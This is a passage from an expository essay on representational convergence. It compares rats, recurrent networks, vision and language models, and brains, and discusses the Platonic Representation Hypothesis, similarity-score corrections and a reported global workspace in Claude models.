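All three give the same final result, and so can mixtures of them. But they may involve different parts of the brain. A change in input could happen in sensory areas, while a change in the selection vector has to happen in the region that makes the decision.

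The three solutions also differ in speed. If the input changes along the axis, relevance makes an immediate difference. In the other two, the difference takes time to develop, so relevance should matter less for pulses that arrive just before the rat chooses. Pagan and colleagues estimated the speed from neural activity and, separately, from how much pulses at different times influenced the rats' choices. The rats varied widely, and a single rat could handle location and pitch differently. The two estimates agreed, with a correlation of −0.73 (negative because a slow neural effect gives late pulses less influence). Shared data are unlikely to explain the correlation, since the neural estimate used pulses from the first half of each trial and the behavioural estimate used pulses from the second.

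These measurements separate fast solutions from slow ones, but they can't distinguish a change in the selection vector from a change in input across the axis. The analysis also assumes that activity settles onto a line and that this line has nearly the same direction in both contexts. The recordings support the second assumption, since the two directions differ by only 1.6 degrees on average.

Pagan and colleagues also trained 1,000 recurrent networks on the task by gradient descent. Most relied mainly on changing the selection vector. But the researchers could build networks with any mixture of the three solutions, and all of these produced average activity much like the rats'. Someone who studied only the trained networks might have concluded that the task requires a change in the selection vector.

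The rats shared a species, a task and an automated training procedure, but these were not enough to determine the computation. The study doesn't show whether the differences came from genes, early wiring or experience. The rats performed about equally well, but their behaviour differed in how much weight they gave to early and late pulses, so a description that included the timing of evidence would assign them slightly different functions.

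## Shared representations in large vision and language models

Unlike the rats and small networks of the last section, which each learned one narrow task, large vision and language models learn from enormous collections of pictures or text. If demanding, varied training pushes separate systems towards the same form, these models should show it. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as networks become more capable, they converge on a shared statistical model of the world, whatever their design and whether they learn from images or words. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real things. Under the hypothesis, photographs and sentences would be two kinds of shadow, and a good enough model of either would recover the world that produces them.

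### Counting shared neighbours

A vision model and a language model have different units, and often different numbers of them, so their activations cannot be compared directly. Huh and colleagues instead compared which items each model represents as similar. They took 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia and gave the pictures to a vision model and the captions to a language model. For each item, they listed the ten others nearest to it in each model. Their score, mutual k-nearest neighbours, is the share of neighbours that appear on both lists, averaged over all items, where k is the length of each list.

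Suppose k is 2 and the item is a penguin. The vision model might put it nearest to a killer whale and a magpie, which are also black and white. The language model might put it nearest to a magpie and an ostrich, which are also birds. The lists share one neighbour out of two, so the penguin scores 0.5. In a collection of ten animals where five scored 0.5 and the rest scored 0, the overall score would be 0.25.

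With 1,024 items and k set to 10, unrelated models would score about 10/1,023, or 0.01. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 0.135 for the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA. On average, the two models share between one and two neighbours out of ten, which is far more than chance, although most neighbours still differ. Huh and colleagues based their hypothesis less on the size of such scores than on the finding that better language models agreed more with vision models.

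### Correcting for size and chance

Better models are usually larger, and some measures of similarity rise with size even when two models have nothing in common. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two ways this happens, one of which involves width, the number of values a model uses to represent each item. Measures such as centred kernel alignment (CKA) compare all the pairwise similarities in one model with those in the other. If the models are wide and the items few, chance correlations add up, and unrelated models get a positive score that grows with width.

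The other involves depth. Nobody knows in advance which layers of two models should match, so researchers usually compare every pair of layers and report the highest score. Two models with 12 layers each have 144 pairs, while two with 40 layers each have 1,600. The highest of 1,600 chance scores tends to be higher than the highest of 144.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both by shuffling the captions so that they no longer belong to their pictures, then repeating the whole analysis, including the search for the best pair of layers. Many shuffles show what scores chance alone produces. If τ is a threshold that only about 5% of shuffled scores exceed, and s is the real score, the corrected score is

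(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if s is below τ. Suppose a small model scores 0.4 with a threshold of 0.25, and a larger one scores 0.5 with a threshold of 0.375. Both have a corrected score of 0.2, so the apparent improvement came entirely from size.

They applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using Huh and colleagues' procedure. The correction reduced the correlation between CKA and the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39 for another measure of overall geometry, but stayed near 0.85 for mutual nearest neighbours. Video models showed a similar contrast. A correlation of 0.45 is not negligible, but most of the evidence that the models' overall geometry converges seems to have been an effect of size.

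The models agreed about which items were neighbours but not about how far apart they were. For example, if one model places three items at 0, 1 and 3 on a line and another places them at 0, 1 and 100, every item has the same nearest neighbour in both despite the different distances. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on local neighbourhoods. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the measures that still showed agreement after the correction differ from the others in what they compare as well as in scale, so the contrast may not simply be between local and global structure.

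### How local is a neighbourhood?

Koepke and colleagues doubt that the surviving agreement is local. In a collection of 1,024 items, an item's ten nearest neighbours make up about 1% of the collection. For a photograph of a car, the collection may contain only a few other vehicles. Those vehicles will then be among its nearest neighbours in both models, even if one model organizes cars by pose and the other by make.

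To test this, they kept the same queries but enlarged the collection from which neighbours were drawn. With 15 million items, the score for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008, or about one shared neighbour for every twelve queries. That is still well above chance, but two models with the same representation would agree however many items there were. Pairs of models trained on the same kind of data kept their agreement as the collection grew, so a larger collection doesn't lower agreement for every pair. Agreement between vision and language also held steady when Koepke and colleagues compared the nearest 1% of items instead of a fixed number.

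This looks like the problem of grain again. The models share broad categories but arrange the items within each category differently. A caption often omits a car's pose, and a picture may not show who designed the car, so it is hard to see how either model could recover the other's arrangement exactly.

The evidence is mixed on whether agreement between vision and language models is still rising. Koepke and colleagues found that it stopped rising with recent language models, and that it fell when a picture could have several valid captions. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) reports that it continues to rise in newer models if the captions are clean and informative. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because agreement can keep rising while remaining coarse. The same paper also finds that vision and language models agree much less with each other than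 models of the same kind do. Like Koepke and colleagues, *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) allows many captions per picture, as well as many pictures per caption, but it concludes that the models share subtle distinctions that match human judgments. However, distinctions that are subtle within a limited set of pictures may still be coarse in a collection of millions.

### Neurons, features and circuits

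Even if two models agreed perfectly about distances, their individual units might not match, because rotating all of a model's representations changes what each unit does without changing any distance. Koepke and colleagues mention an early result about individual units. In 2023, Dravid and colleagues described "Rosetta Neurons", units that respond to similar visual concepts in vision models with different designs, tasks and training data.

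Such units are not necessarily common. In 2024, Wes Gurnee and colleagues compared versions of the early language model GPT-2 that differed only in their random starting weights. Between 1% and 5% of the neurons consistently responded to the same text across versions. Sharing a task, training data and design was therefore not enough to determine what most neurons do.

Single neurons may be the wrong parts to compare, since a network can spread one concept over many of them. Researchers try to undo this with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. But Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported in 2025 that autoencoders trained on the same activations with different random starts shared only about 30% of their features in one large test. If features from two models don't match, the mismatch may therefore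 come partly from the autoencoders.

Circuits can carry out the same algorithm with different components. Curt Tigges and colleagues (2024) tracked the circuits for several simple language tasks during training, in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The attention heads that did a given job sometimes changed, but the overall algorithm stayed the same, and models of different sizes had similar algorithms. These models came from one family and were trained on the same data, so their similarity is weaker evidence of what the tasks require than a match between unrelated models would be.

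### Only brains align with brains

If capable models approach an accurate representation of the world, and brains have one too, then whatever makes models' representations more alike should also make them more like those in brains. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) sets out this prediction for language. In vision, researchers have long compared models with brains by testing how well a model's activations predict brain activity, or whether the model and the brain represent the same images as similar.

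Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026), in *Only Brains Align with Brains*, show that such scores can establish little. They compared 47 vision models with brain scans of ten people watching short video clips. V-JEPA 2, which learns from video without labels, scored best. But in most brain regions several other models did about equally well, including CLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions, and a model trained to recover the three-dimensional layout of a scene. On one measure, the best models predicted a person's brain activity at least as well as another person's brain did.

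Höfling and colleagues then added a stricter test. A brain region resembles some regions more than others, so they tested whether a model that matches a region also has that region's pattern of resemblances. Suppose one person's V1 scores 1, 0.7 and 0.4 when compared with another person's V1, V2 and V4, which are successive visual areas of the cortex. One model scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 on the same comparisons, and another scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9. Both models match V1 equally well, but the first model's pattern has a correlation of 1 with the brain's, and the second's has a correlation of 0. The second model may be useful for predicting V1, but it resembles V4 just as much, so it is a poor model of what V1 in particular does.

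The patterns were very similar from one person to the next, but no model matched a brain as closely as the brains matched each other. V-JEPA 2 did badly on this test in most regions despite its high scores on the ordinary one. Models can therefore reach human-like scores on the usual measures without the human pattern. The gap doesn't show that seeing requires that pattern, because the people shared a species and a process of brain development. The scans average over many neurons and over time, so they can't show whether even two people's brains match in finer detail.

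The result also bears on the contravariance principle. Höfling and colleagues cite evidence that vision models no longer become more like brains as their performance improves. They suggest that earlier improvements increased the resemblance because both models and brains adapted to regularities in natural images, such as the similarity of neighbouring points. If so, the resemblance came from general features useful for many visual tasks, and a network could use those features to solve a particular task in quite different ways.

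### A global workspace in language models

In July 2026, Gurnee, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic claimed a much more specific convergence with the brain. Their paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, compares the company's Claude models with global workspace theory, an influential but disputed account of conscious access. According to the theory, the brain does most of its work in specialized processes that run in parallel and outside awareness. A small amount of information enters a shared workspace, which makes it available to many processes at once, so people can talk about it, hold it in mind and reason with it. The paper takes no position on whether the models have experiences.

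Their method, the Jacobian lens, identifies words that a model is poised to produce. For each layer and each word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary, it finds a direction in the activations that makes the model more likely to produce that word, either immediately or later. Averaging the effect over 1,000 varied texts separates a general tendency to produce the word from the word's role in one sentence. Only a few of these directions are strongly active at any moment, and Gurnee and colleagues use the term J-space for the part of the activity that those few directions make up.

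The J-space supports report, as expected, because the lens is built to find content that the model can report. The same content also takes part in silent reasoning. Given the words "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the animal as a spider before it can answer 8. The lens detected "spider" in the middle layers, though the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed to 6. On 50 such questions, these swaps produced the intended new answer 54% of the time in the smallest of three Claude models and 70% in the other two.

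One swap can also affect several operations. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Across sixteen operations on countries, animals, months and numbers, such swaps worked in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 with a stronger swap. These rates are fairly modest for a format that is supposed to be available everywhere. Gurnee and colleagues found that most failures involved concepts that were only weakly active in the J-space to begin with. Swaps worked least often for numbers, perhaps because the model represents them differently.

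The J-space influences the model's answers more than its small share of the activity would suggest. In a test where the model named an item it had thought of, the J-space part of a concept accounted for 6% to 7% of the variation in the concept's representation. Swapping that part alone brought the replacement into the model's top five answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% for swapping the rest of the representation.

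Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the neural version of global workspace theory, compared these findings with the brain in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). They call the discovery a landmark but also list differences, several of which Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge.

| Feature | Brain, according to the theory | Claude models |
|---|---|---|
| Contents available for report and flexible reasoning | Yes | Yes |
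| Routine processing can bypass the workspace | Yes | Yes, in the tasks tested |
| Capacity | Very limited; working memory holds about 3 or 4 items | About 25 active word directions, but only around six unrelated items |
| Entry | Sudden "ignition" about a quarter of a second after a stimulus | A sharp choice between interpretations about a third of the way through the layers; full ignition not shown |
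| How contents spread | Loops between brain areas | One pass through the layers, plus attention to earlier words |
| Dedicated parts | Neurons with long axons | None found; the same units carry other content |
| Separate specialized modules | Yes | Not clearly identified |
| Spontaneous activity without input | Yes | Largely absent |

The two systems mostly agree in the upper rows, which concern what the workspace does, and differ in the physical arrangements below them. Capacity and entry fall in between, because the resemblance depends on how one counts an "item" and how sudden a change has to be. The difference in loops may matter less than it seems, since a network can imitate a few rounds of a loop with successive layers. It can also continue its reasoning by writing words and reading them back.

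Gurnee and colleagues conclude that this organization is "a solution that learning systems converge on when faced with the right computational pressures". The pressure they have in mind is plausible, since a system that has to use an intermediate result in many unforeseeable ways benefits from storing it once in a format that many processes can read. But two cases are weak evidence for a claim about learning systems in general, and these two are not fully independent. Language models learn from text by people, who write about what their own workspace, if they have one, lets them report, so a model might acquire some of that organization by imitation.

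The design of transformers probably helps too. Every layer reads from and writes to one running total, so a shared channel exists before training. This can't be the whole explanation, because all of a model's content passes through this channel, yet later layers amplify the J-space directions up to about ten times as strongly as random ones. Training must have favoured them. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes the neuroscientists' reply and a replication of some of the findings on a non-Claude model by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. A stronger test would be to look for a workspace in networks that learned from something other than human language, or whose layers don't share a channel.

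### Why a shared representation leaves the algorithm open

An experiment by Gurnee and colleagues shows why finding the same representation twice doesn't establish that the procedure is the same. They gave a model passages in Spanish and set it four kinds of task. The lens detected the word "Spanish" about equally often in all four. The researchers then replaced it with "French". Asked to name the language, the model answered "French", and asked for a famous author who wrote in it, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and could still detect when a sentence in another language interrupted the text. The representation was present in all four tasks, but the model relied on it for only some of them, which comparing activations alone would not have revealed.

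Two vision models could place every photograph in the same position and still identify the animal in it by different methods. One might compare it with stored examples, while the other checks for features such as wings. Nearest-neighbour scores describe how a model arranges items at one layer, but not how it produced that arrangement or how it then uses it.

Interventions come closer to identifying the algorithm because they test which representations a model uses and in what order. In the web-spinning example and others like it, swapping the intermediate concept took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer, as expected if the model uses the concept to find the answer. But several algorithms can still fit the results of interventions, as Méloux and colleagues found with their XOR networks. Many detailed procedures would also fit the coarse description "think of the animal, then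 count its legs."

### Task, data, architecture and optimizer

When two large models have similar representations, the task is only one possible reason. The models may also have similar training data, the same architecture or the same training method. Researchers more often compare whatever models are available than models chosen to hold some of these factors constant.

Höfling and colleagues' collection includes 26 networks with the same design, each trained on a different visual task using the same 4 million indoor scenes. All 26 matched the brain less well than every other model in the study. Since their tasks varied so widely, the narrow range of scenes is a likely reason. This fits an earlier study by Conwell and colleagues (2024), which found that very different architectures matched the brain about equally well and that the variety of training images made the most consistent difference.

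Vision and language models make it harder to separate the data from the world the data describe. The models in *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* learned from separate collections of pictures and text, so their agreement does not come from having seen the same examples. But people tend to photograph and write about the same kinds of things. Two models could therefore share categories because their data reflect the same human interests, whether or not those categories are the best way to divide up the world. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) stresses that any similarity score reflects the inputs as well as the models, so the choice of test items matters too.

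How closely a text model's representations agree with those of vision models depends heavily on what the text model learns to predict, and not only on how capable it is. Most language models learn by predicting the next word. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) studies networks that instead learn by predicting their own representation of one piece of data from a related piece. It proves that two such networks trained on different kinds of data will learn the same representation up to a rotation, provided that both kinds depict the same world and the related pieces correspond to the same states of it. Pictures and captions meet these conditions only roughly. In practice, a text network of this type with 109 million parameters agreed with vision models better than did language models 660 times its size that were trained on far more text.

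None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights. Nearly all large models learn by some form of gradient descent, so agreement among them could reflect the biases of that method as well as what their tasks require. Kumar and colleagues' two skull networks are a reason to take that possibility seriously, though their training differed in more than the optimizer. A cleaner test would be to train networks of one design on the same data by very different methods, which is feasible for small networks but would be expensive for models of this size.
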